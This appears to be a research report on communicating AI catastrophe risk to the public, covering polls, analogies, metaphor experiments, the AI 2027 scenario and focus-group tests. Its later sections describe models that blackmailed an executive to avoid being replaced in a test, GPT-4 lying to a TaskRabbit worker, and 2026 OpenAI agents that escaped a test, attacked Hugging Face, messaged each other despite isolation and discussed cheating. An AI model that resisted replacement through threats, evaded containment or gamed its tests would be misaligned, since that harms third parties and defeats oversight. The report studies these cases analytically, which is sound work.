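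The post's claim that "nothing happened" after the warnings of September 2026 is too strong. The post appeared only a month after those warnings, and the march took place six months before them and in a different country from the survey. The post also treats AI's absence from a Gallup list of 16 worries in March as a sign that people weren't worried, but respondents couldn't choose a worry that Gallup didn't offer. People can also consistently fear future systems while using today's chatbots. Still, far more people say they fear extinction than do anything visible about it.

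Perhaps many people don't hold the belief firmly enough to act on it. Survey respondents can call extinction "somewhat likely" without any consequence to themselves, and the headline figures change greatly with the wording of the question. If this is the main reason people don't act, adding a suggested action to a warning would achieve little, because most of the audience was never very frightened.

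Trippenbach and colleagues think the danger seems unreal for two further reasons. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves faster and faster seems far-fetched to them. They also engage less with a danger they can't connect to their own lives, which was Jain's explanation too. Both tendencies are well documented in other settings, but neither explains why people do so little even when they say they think extinction is likely.

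Low efficacy would better explain the gap between what people tell pollsters and what they do. They may mean what they say but see no action that would work. This fits the fear-appeal research and gives communicators the most to work with, since offering a credible action should then narrow the gap. But free-riding predicts the same inactivity. Most people who hold a majority opinion on any subject never campaign for it, even when they know whom to call. If free-riding is the cause, the wording of a warning matters less than whether a friend or a local group asks people to take part.

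Campaigns also need time to build such groups. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, said of the London march, "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last." Even if its message worked, a movement that is still growing would look small compared with the numbers in the polls.

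## What do comparisons with nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate and tobacco get across?

The best-known comparison comes from the 2023 statement on AI risk, which put extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The statement compares only the importance of these risks, so people could sign it without believing that AI resembles a bomb or a virus in any other way. That probably made it easier to collect signatures, but the statement doesn't explain how AI could kill anyone.

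António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further and proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI version of the American agency that regulates nuclear plants. These proposals assume that AI resembles nuclear technology in ways that matter for controlling it, which is a much bigger claim than saying the two are equally important.

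### How an analogy works

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that people understand an analogy by applying relations from a case they know to a new one. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system should conclude that electrons surround the nucleus as planets surround the sun, not that the nucleus is hot and yellow. They may also conclude that electrons follow neat orbits, which is false, and a beginner can't tell which relations to leave out. Someone who hears that AI is like nuclear weapons may learn that it could endanger everyone, but may also infer that only governments can build it or that it does nothing until somebody presses a button.

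Listeners also have their own comparisons. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from members of the public, which included an assistant, a brain, a child and a friend. Someone who thinks of AI as a helpful assistant may find a comparison with a bomb absurd.

Analogies can matter in policy too. The Rockefeller Foundation describes the 1965 debate over Vietnam within Lyndon Johnson's administration as ultimately a dispute between rival historical comparisons. But officials may choose the comparison that suits a policy they already favour, so showing whether an analogy changes anyone's view requires an experiment.

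### Do metaphors change policy views?

The best-known experiments are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a report on rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the beast group suggested mainly policing and punishment, compared with 56% of the virus group. Only 3% named the metaphor as an influence on their answer. In a second experiment, the two reports differed by a single word, and the result was similar (71% against 54%).

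The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report. That experiment was small, but it suggests that a metaphor works by affecting how people interpret what they read next. If so, speakers who use a comparison should open with it.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a group who read that crime was a "problem". In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, 53% of the beast group, 55% of the virus group and 56% of the "problem" group made policing or punishment their first choice. In the two experiments where the researchers also asked for people's views beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used.

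The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They mainly disputed Steen and colleagues' decision to count neighbourhood watch schemes, one of the policies on the list, as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure social reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had rated these schemes at 59 in 2011 but at 37 in 2014. After reclassifying the schemes as reform, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported a metaphor effect in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment. Reclassifying an answer after a null result makes it easier to find an effect by chance, but they also reported the effect in a new experiment that left out the disputed policy.

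A metaphor may therefore shift some people's policy choices, but probably not by much. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors for AI, notes that even in the first experiment, most of the virus group still wanted enforcement. The effect could be larger for AI, since few people have settled views on AI treaties. It could also be smaller, because people know what to do about a wild beast, but few know how governments control nuclear material.

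### Four comparisons

Policy scholars have written far more about the comparison with nuclear weapons than about the other three. The Institute for Law & AI's list of 55 analogies for AI includes nuclear weapons but not pandemics, climate change or tobacco. The judgements below on those three therefore rest on argument rather than on a comparable body of research.

| Comparison | Relation it should convey | Where it fits | Where it fails | Policy it suggests |
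|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States compete for something that endangers them all | Rival powers; civilian and military uses | AI is software with countless uses, and companies lead its development | Treaties, inspections and chip controls, or a race to win |
| Pandemics | A small problem grows too fast for a late response | Software can copy itself; laboratories can fail to contain it | A virus has no goals, and companies release AI on purpose | Containment rules, monitoring, emergency plans |
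| Climate change | Each actor gains while everyone shares the harm | Companies and countries fear falling behind | Few companies build the most advanced AI, and harm could be sudden | International limits, a scientific panel |
| Tobacco | Companies know of a harm and dispute it | Companies hold evidence that outsiders can't see | AI company heads warn of catastrophe themselves | Disclosure, warning labels, liability |

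### Nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Their usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies have peaceful and military uses, could change the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale.

Several of the works propose controlling advanced chips the way governments control uranium. Chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, whereas an inspector can't easily tell what software is for. Hatz also reports the parallel's limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. And if a finished AI model leaks, other people can copy it without the chips used to make it, which they can't do with uranium.

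Many scholars also criticise the idea of an IAEA for AI. Software changes faster than an international agency can respond, and private companies play a much larger part in AI than they did in early nuclear research. Governments don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

For a speaker urging restraint, the least welcome association of the nuclear comparison is the arms race. Hatz found that scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole, because AI isn't a specific weapon, though they see a risk of arms races in military AI. A listener who knows only the outline of the Cold War may conclude that the safest course is to develop the technology first. People have used nuclear history to argue both for international inspections and for a government programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.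 The comparison therefore supports restraint only if the speaker explains why racing would be dangerous.

Hatz defends the comparison even where the technologies differ, because we can also learn from policies that failed. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. One of the reviewed works attributes this to Soviet fears that the plan would preserve American dominance, and concludes that rivals would also reject an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead. Policy analysts can use the analogy this way, but someone who hears "AI is like nuclear weapons" in a short interview probably just thinks of the bomb.

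### Pandemics

The pandemic comparison is mainly about timing. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so a government that waits until the problem looks serious has waited too long. Communicators often describe AI progress as exponential too. But an outbreak grows because each case infects others, while AI has improved largely because companies keep spending on chips and research, which they could decide to stop doing. If AI systems did most of the research, AI progress would resemble an outbreak more closely, because each generation would help to produce the next.

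Laboratory leaks are a closer parallel. Researchers who study a dangerous virus rely on sealed rooms and strict procedures, and a single mistake can endanger people who never agreed to the risk. The escape of OpenAI agents from a controlled test in 2026 was a similar failure. In 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs. The parallel fails once testing ends, because an AI company sells its product to millions of people, while a laboratory still tries to keep the virus inside.

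A virus also doesn't plan its escape, and survivors often become immune. The comparison may confuse listeners too, because an engineered pandemic is one of the catastrophes people fear from AI misuse. A speaker who says "AI is like a pandemic" needs to make clear that they don't mean "AI could help someone cause a pandemic".

### Climate change

Climate change is a familiar example of a collective action problem, in which each actor does what benefits them and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose ten AI companies can each gain 3 units by rushing development, and each one that rushes does 10 units of harm, shared equally among the ten. A company that rushes gains 3 and bears 1 unit of its own harm, so it ends up 2 better off whatever the others do. If all ten rush, each gains 3 and bears 10, a net loss of 7. All ten would be better off if they agreed not to rush, but a company that promised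 this alone would leave itself worse off.

Extinction doesn't quite fit this calculation, because nobody can pass most of the harm on to others. A chief executive who expects AI to kill everyone also expects to die, but may still carry on if they think a rival would build the same system anyway. A speaker who uses the climate comparison should explain that belief about rivals.

AI may be easier to control than carbon emissions, since almost everyone causes emissions but only a few companies build the most advanced AI. In other ways, comparing AI to climate change is too reassuring, because global warming builds up over decades and thermometers record it, whereas people might lose control of an AI system with little warning. The comparison better fits the argument that humanity could gradually hand over its decisions to AI.

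Comparing AI to climate change suggests international limits and a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments. But AI experts don't agree on the chance of catastrophe the way scientists agree that people are warming the planet. Mentioning climate change may also bring its political divisions into the debate about AI, or remind people of a danger they consider more urgent. Many of the younger Americans who rejected the 2023 statement had climate change in mind.

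### Tobacco

Cigarette companies publicly disputed that smoking causes cancer long after their own researchers had evidence of it. Lawsuits later made their internal documents public, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 American states more than $200 billion over 25 years. A campaigner who compares AI with tobacco is saying that the public shouldn't rely on companies to report the dangers of their own products. The comparison fits AI companies in one respect, since outsiders often can't see the full results of the safety tests these companies run.

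Tobacco is a weak comparison for extinction risk because tobacco executives denied the harm, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have warned of catastrophe and called for slower development. Doctors could also count the deaths from smoking, but there is no data on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The comparison works better for a harm that has already occurred, such as a chatbot's effect on children, when there is evidence that a company knew and kept quiet. Without that evidence, anyone who makes the comparison is accusing the company of fraud without support.

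Liability also works differently for AI catastrophe. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, but damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, and after extinction nobody could sue. Nuclear power law partly addresses this problem. According to Hatz, it often makes the plant's operator liable, limits the amount and requires insurance or a government guarantee. A campaigner could therefore use tobacco to explain why companies need outside scrutiny and nuclear power to explain how liability might work.

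### Do these comparisons overstate or understate AI?

Some critics object to all four comparisons because each treats AI as a hazard. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports a rival view that large AI models resemble libraries, because they give people access to what others have written, and also resemble markets or bureaucracies, because they reorganise that information on a huge scale. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that treating it like a weapon would concentrate power in a few hands. Making Science Public (2024), a blog on science and language, quotes a similar objection that nuclear-style regulation would protect technology companies from competition without preventing powerful AI.

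Others think the comparisons are too mild. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that a nuclear bomb can't decide whom to attack or invent a stronger bomb, whereas AI could do both. Viruses, carbon dioxide and cigarettes can't make plans or decisions either. Speakers can use these comparisons to explain the scale of a danger, its speed or the incentives behind it, but not to explain misalignment. For that, they need a comparison that involves another intelligence, such as Stuart Russell's gorillas.

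Whether AI is more like a library or a rival depends on whether future systems will pursue goals of their own, which no analogy can settle. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) rejects claims that AI is "just like" something familiar, arguing that modern AI is fundamentally new and that such comparisons can mislead a general audience. But people will compare a new technology with something they know anyway, and a communicator can at least say where the comparison fails, as in "Like nuclear weapons, AI could endanger everyone, but unlike them it might act without anyone giving an order."

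### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested how the public responds to any of these four comparisons with AI. The nearest tests of metaphor concern bias. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. People who read that AI "amplifies" society's biases were less likely than people who read nothing to think of it as objective and accurate. But the text also explained how AI uses data, so the explanation, rather than the metaphor, may have caused the difference.

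*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* also compared two framings of AI, "social progress" and "Pandora's box". People who saw the "social progress" version supported AI more. Because that version praised AI while the other warned about it, the difference in support doesn't show how much the choice of metaphor contributed.

A better experiment would pair each comparison with a plain text that makes the same point without it. For tobacco, the plain text would say that companies may hide what they know about a product's dangers. Four groups would each read one of the comparisons, four would each read one of the plain texts, and a ninth would read nothing. To see what people took from each comparison, researchers would ask them how AI could cause a catastrophe and whether it would need a human order to do so. They would also measure support for treaties, emergency planning, liability and a national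 race to build AI first, then repeat all the questions a few weeks later.

The dispute over neighbourhood watch schemes shows why researchers should first find out which policies people associate with each comparison. They would also need almost 1,600 people in each group, or about 14,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55%.

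## Do scenarios, demonstrations and real incidents persuade better than arguments?

Besides comparing AI to bombs or viruses, communicators can show AI itself doing harm, in a story about the future, a laboratory test or a real incident. Focus groups in August 2026 suggest that an account of a real incident can make catastrophe plausible to people who were unmoved by warnings from company leaders. The evidence on scenarios and laboratory tests is weaker, because we know roughly how many people saw some of them but very little about what those people believed afterwards.

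### How stories persuade

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied transportation, their term for absorption in a story, when the reader's attention, feelings and mental images are all focused on its events. Participants read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Those who reported being more absorbed agreed more with beliefs the story suggested, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom, and picked out fewer passages that rang false. Calling the story fact or fiction made little difference.

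One explanation is that absorbed readers don't look for objections. Someone who would dispute the sentence "a misaligned system might resist correction" may accept the same event when it happens in a story. This can also mislead readers, since the single stabbing in the murder story is no evidence about how dangerous psychiatric patients are in general. However, Green and Brock mostly measured absorption rather than controlling it, so people may have become absorbed because they already found the story believable.

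Reviews that pool many experiments find that stories persuade, but not that they reliably persuade better than other evidence. Braddock and Dillard (2016) found correlations of a little under 0.2 between receiving a story and holding the beliefs and attitudes it promoted. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistics in health messages had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. Freling and colleagues (2020) found that anecdotes did better than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for instance by a severe threat to their own health, and worse when they weren't. AI catastrophe is an extremely severe threat, but many people feel no personal connection with it, so it's unclear from this research which kind of message would work better.

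### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the main hazard of scenarios, which is that added details can make a scenario seem more probable even though they cannot raise its probability. They had asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension.

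The longer version can't be more likely, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Rating a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts is the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives people a reason for the suspension, which makes the suspension easier to imagine, and people judge what is easier to imagine to be more probable.

The same thing can happen with a story about AI. The percentages in this table are made up, and each is the chance of a step if the earlier steps have already happened.

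| Step in the story | Chance of this step | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies automate most AI research by 2030 | 80% | 80% |
| AI progress becomes several times faster | 70% | 56% |
| The resulting system has a goal nobody intended | 60% | 34% |
| Its developers don't notice in time | 70% | 24% |
| It overpowers human resistance | 50% | 12% |

Each step in the story has at least a 50% chance and leads naturally to the next, but the chance that all of them happen is only about one in eight. If the writer adds that Chinese spies steal the system, and the theft has a 50% chance, the story's probability falls to about 6%. Readers may still find the longer story more convincing, because the theft explains why everyone is in such a hurry.

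The 12% is only the chance of catastrophe by this route, but people can also make the opposite mistake and treat it as the total chance. If there were three independent routes with a 12% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.88³, or 32%. Eliezer Yudkowsky has also warned that a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and forgetting to assume, at each one, that the earlier steps have happened. A communicator who tells a story should therefore give probabilities for both the broad outcome and the particular story, or at least say that they are different.

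### AI 2027 as a piece of communication

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It describes the next few years almost as a history, in dated chapters that follow an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps competing with a Chinese rival and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the alternative "slowdown" ending, people keep control.

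Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a situation in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text in what they call an engaging style. They say that their goal was predictive accuracy and that the scenario isn't a recommendation. Chubb and colleagues suggest asking of any AI story who is telling it, in what genre and for what purpose. The genre of *AI 2027* is hard to judge because a reader can't easily tell which details come from the forecast and which from the storytelling.

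Few documents about AI policy have reached as many people as the scenario AI 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post by the scenario's publishers, reports almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and promotes work on AI risk, made a long video about the scenario. By December it had 8.9 million views and had been watched for about 1.4 million hours, according to ChanaMessinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*. That is about nine and a half minutes per view, far longer than people spend reading a message in a survey. But no experiment seems to have tested what readers or viewers concluded.

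JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the danger required it, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, which quotes the interview, says that many readers take the scenario as a recommendation, and as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. Vance's answer fits that criticism, but he may have held this view of China before he read the scenario. Readers can conclude from a story about a race that the race must be won, even when everyone in the story dies because people lose control of AI while racing.

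Other critics disputed the forecast. Some thought it underrated China, while others expected bottlenecks in AI research to prevent the sudden acceleration in 2027. One reader found that a model used to produce the dates would have predicted human-level AI within a few years even from a starting point as weak as what he called "a sloth with an abacus". AI Futures Project conceded that it had built that part quickly and crudely, but replied that the trend was still plausible from AI's actual starting point and that another method had mattered more to its forecast.

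The title caused a simpler misunderstanding. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, can still expect the event to come after 2028. Alexander had subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but few people repeat subtitles. In September 2026 the Argentine outlet Perfil retold the scenario under the title *Cómo sería el día en el que la IA nos mate* ("What the day AI kills us would be like"), though it also told readers that the authors didn't claim to know when this would happen, or that it would.

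### Has the scenario come true so far?

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that most of the group's qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace, but measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the best score on a test of programming skill was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the group had predicted 85%. The group also disclosed an error in a graph it had shared with the AI 2027 scenario. Progress in the length of coding task that AI can complete was 0.66 times as fast as the original graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a corrected version predicted.

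By November they thought real events had moved ahead of the scenario. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4%.

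That verdict depends heavily on one report, and some of the findings behind the report's conclusions about risk are redacted, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. By Naam's figures, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could reliably finish grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implied.

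Even if everything *AI 2027* predicted for the period so far had come true, that would mainly confirm the first part of the scenario, about how fast AI improves. The catastrophe comes later and depends on further steps, including what goals the AI acquires. A communicator who says "*AI 2027* has been right so far" encourages the audience to trust an ending that nobody has been able to check.

### The blackmail test

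Laboratory tests have an advantage over scenarios, which is that a real AI system does something in them. The most famous is a test that Anthropic described in May 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4, and expanded in *Agentic Misalignment* (Aengus Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The expanded version worked like this:

1. The researchers told the model that it was an email assistant at an invented American company and gave it the goal of advancing American competitiveness.
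2. It read emails showing that the company was changing direction and that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal.
3. Other emails revealed that the same executive was having an affair.
4. The model could then send emails of its own. Nobody told it to blackmail anyone.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Leading models from three other companies did so in about 80%. In the earlier version, the researchers had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement.

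Much of the press led with the blackmail and mentioned only later that the company was invented. TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", which sounds as if real engineers had been threatened. The BBC's headline also didn't say the scenario was fictional, but its article explained the set-up and the two options. People who read only the headline would have got a much stronger claim than the test supports.

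### Are such tests contrived?

The best-developed criticism is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Trainers and journalists were thrilled when a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement collapsed after another researcher, Herb Terrace, systematically recorded his own chimpanzee's signing and found that its trainers had been prompting it without realising.

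Summerfield and colleagues criticize scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated terms. They object that the blackmail story put the model under strong pressure and blocked other ways to reach its goal. They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. The result shows that a model can produce blackmail, but it reveals little about how often one would do so in ordinary use.

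In another of their examples, a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert and then informs it that a different dessert is better. If the model wavers between the two, they consider this formally equivalent to many findings about AI resisting shutdown, though nobody calls it a threat to humanity. The comparison is a good test of whether a result is frightening only because of its cover story. But the cover story still matters, because developers train models to refuse to do harm and don't train them to stick to a particular dessert.

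Lynch and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They acknowledged that their scenarios were artificial and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. In a related test, they examined whether models would leak company secrets. The models overwhelmingly refused in a control condition where their goal didn't conflict with the company's and nobody threatened to replace them. The researchers also asked Claude to write whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was playing along with an obvious fiction, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

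Another reply is that a safety test should be extreme. Car makers crash cars into walls, though few drivers do, to find out what fails before it fails on a road. That justifies running the test, but not reporting the result as if it had happened on a road.

Popular accounts of AI incidents can leave out important circumstances. In one, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. The lie is still interesting, but the model was far less independent than the popular version suggests.

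An accurate one-sentence account of the blackmail test might be, "In an invented situation that left it almost no other way to avoid being replaced, an AI model usually chose blackmail." This is less dramatic than the headlines, but listeners who later look up the test won't feel tricked. It also counters the belief that an AI can only do harm when someone tells it to.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of what people believe after reading about such a test or watching a live demonstration. Campaigners show legislators live demonstrations, such as voice cloning. The presenter usually tells the system what to do, so these demonstrations illustrate misuse and may do little to explain loss of control.

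### Dial tests before and after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with some of their safeguards reduced. METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI took a week to realise its own agents were responsible.

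The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk at the time. It held focus groups with dials on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

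For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with a simple account of the breach. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real. It had expected that starting with present-day concerns would be enough to make people take catastrophe seriously, but concluded that the script also needed an example of actual harm.

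The script that worked started with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy, and moved on to the breach. It then described people using AI to cause catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI becoming a threat by itself. It ended with six policies:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
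- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

The breach made the danger more plausible, but support for these policies may not have depended on it, since participants in the first round had supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that China wouldn't restrain itself if America did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government would enforce them competently.

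Engagious also tested an opposing script that promised enormous gains from AI in health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of its claims, including that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. A more modest case for AI might have been more persuasive.

These results are the closest to a direct comparison between an incident and another kind of message, but the evidence is weak. The summary omits the number of participants, who funded the research and the dial scores. The study had no control group. Engagious also made at least two other changes between the rounds. It added an open admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes, or differences between the people in each round,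 could explain why the second script was more convincing.

Another problem is that the breach replaced the first script's appeal to the authority of three executives, rather than an explanation of how training can produce unintended goals. The result suggests that an incident persuades conservatives better than those executives do, but it doesn't show that incidents persuade better than arguments.

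Admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction also had a drawback. Participants started bringing up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood. They could connect the danger with these familiar films, but the machines in them have motives that the agents in the breach may not have had.

### What an incident is evidence of

People have drawn very different conclusions from this breach. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, used it in a series of lectures as evidence that AI systems might try to seize power. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. They add that two main escalations were missing: the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles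 to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

Fortune's commentary focused on security and argued that every company should rethink how it protects itself from AI agents. The Czech news article *Bill Gates tvrdí, že šéfové technologických firem bagatelizují hrozbu umělé inteligence* (iDNES.cz, 2026) described AI companies as competing to boast that their systems had broken out of tests. Someone who suspects a publicity stunt will probably not worry more about catastrophe after hearing about another breakout.

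A sceptic can make the same objection to the breach as to the blackmail test. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, and PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* explains that it had reduced their cybersecurity safeguards for the test. An attack on the wrong target is less surprising from a system built to hack than from an office assistant. But this time the victim was a real company, and more than 1,200 of the agents had found a way to exchange messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Fortune reports that they discussed how to pass the test, including how to cheat. The breach is a useful illustration of misalignment because the agents' pursuit of a high score is enough to explain much of what happened, without any hatred of humans.

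An honest account of the incident should therefore mention the reduced safeguards and what the agents didn't try to do. Engagious didn't test whether a script with these qualifications would still horrify people.

### Do incidents change opinion for long?

No available poll isolates the effect of the breach. The best baselines come from June 2026, the month before it. Jain's survey found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) and found that 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. Support was already so high that repeating this question could hardly show a further rise.

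By October, 33% of adults in the ABC poll saw a high risk of extinction. The difference between 27% and 33% can't be attributed to the breach, because the questions and populations differ and September's headlines came in between. Navigator Research found slightly more favourable views of AI in early October than in September. And if most of Engagious' participants hadn't heard of the breach a month after Hugging Face disclosed it, it can't have changed many minds by then.

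AI Futures Project had expected something like this. In 2025 it predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polling, even if AI could hack on its own by then, partly because it expected companies to keep the most alarming abilities secret. It also noted that it is hard for an issue to score high on the Gallup question, since climate change, which worries many people, had just scored 1%.

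Gallup has asked Americans the same question about gun control for decades, which allows a clean comparison of opinion before and after a mass shooting. In October 2011, 43% wanted stricter laws on the sale of firearms. In December 2012, days after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School, 58% did. By September 2013, about nine months after the shooting, the share had fallen to 49%, erasing more than half of the rise.

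An incident can still have a lasting effect if it changes a law before attention fades. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and proposals already existed. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. *After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, found that the influence of such events depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use them.

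## Whom do people believe about AI risk?

Most people can't check a claim about misalignment themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe the person making it. In focus groups run by Engagious, warnings from company leaders convinced liberals more than conservatives, and polls show that many people distrust those leaders. But the few experiments about AI that changed only the speaker found that who spoke made little difference, though none of them tested a warning of catastrophe.

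### What makes a source credible

In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles credited to different sources. One article, on whether atomic submarines were feasible, was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23% of readers moved towards the article's conclusion when the source was credible, and about 7% when it was not. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

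Psychologists usually divide credibility into expertise (the speaker knows the truth), honesty (the speaker says what they believe) and goodwill (the speaker cares about the audience). An audience may rate the head of an AI company high on expertise and low on goodwill. The Decoder reported that in March 2026 only 5% of Americans thought AI development was being driven by organisations that represent their interests, while 47% thought it was not.

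Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a survey in which Americans saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. This was mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence, believing that AI science was causing unintended consequences. These views did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025. But people who think AI scientists are reckless may still readily believe one who says the field is building something dangerous.

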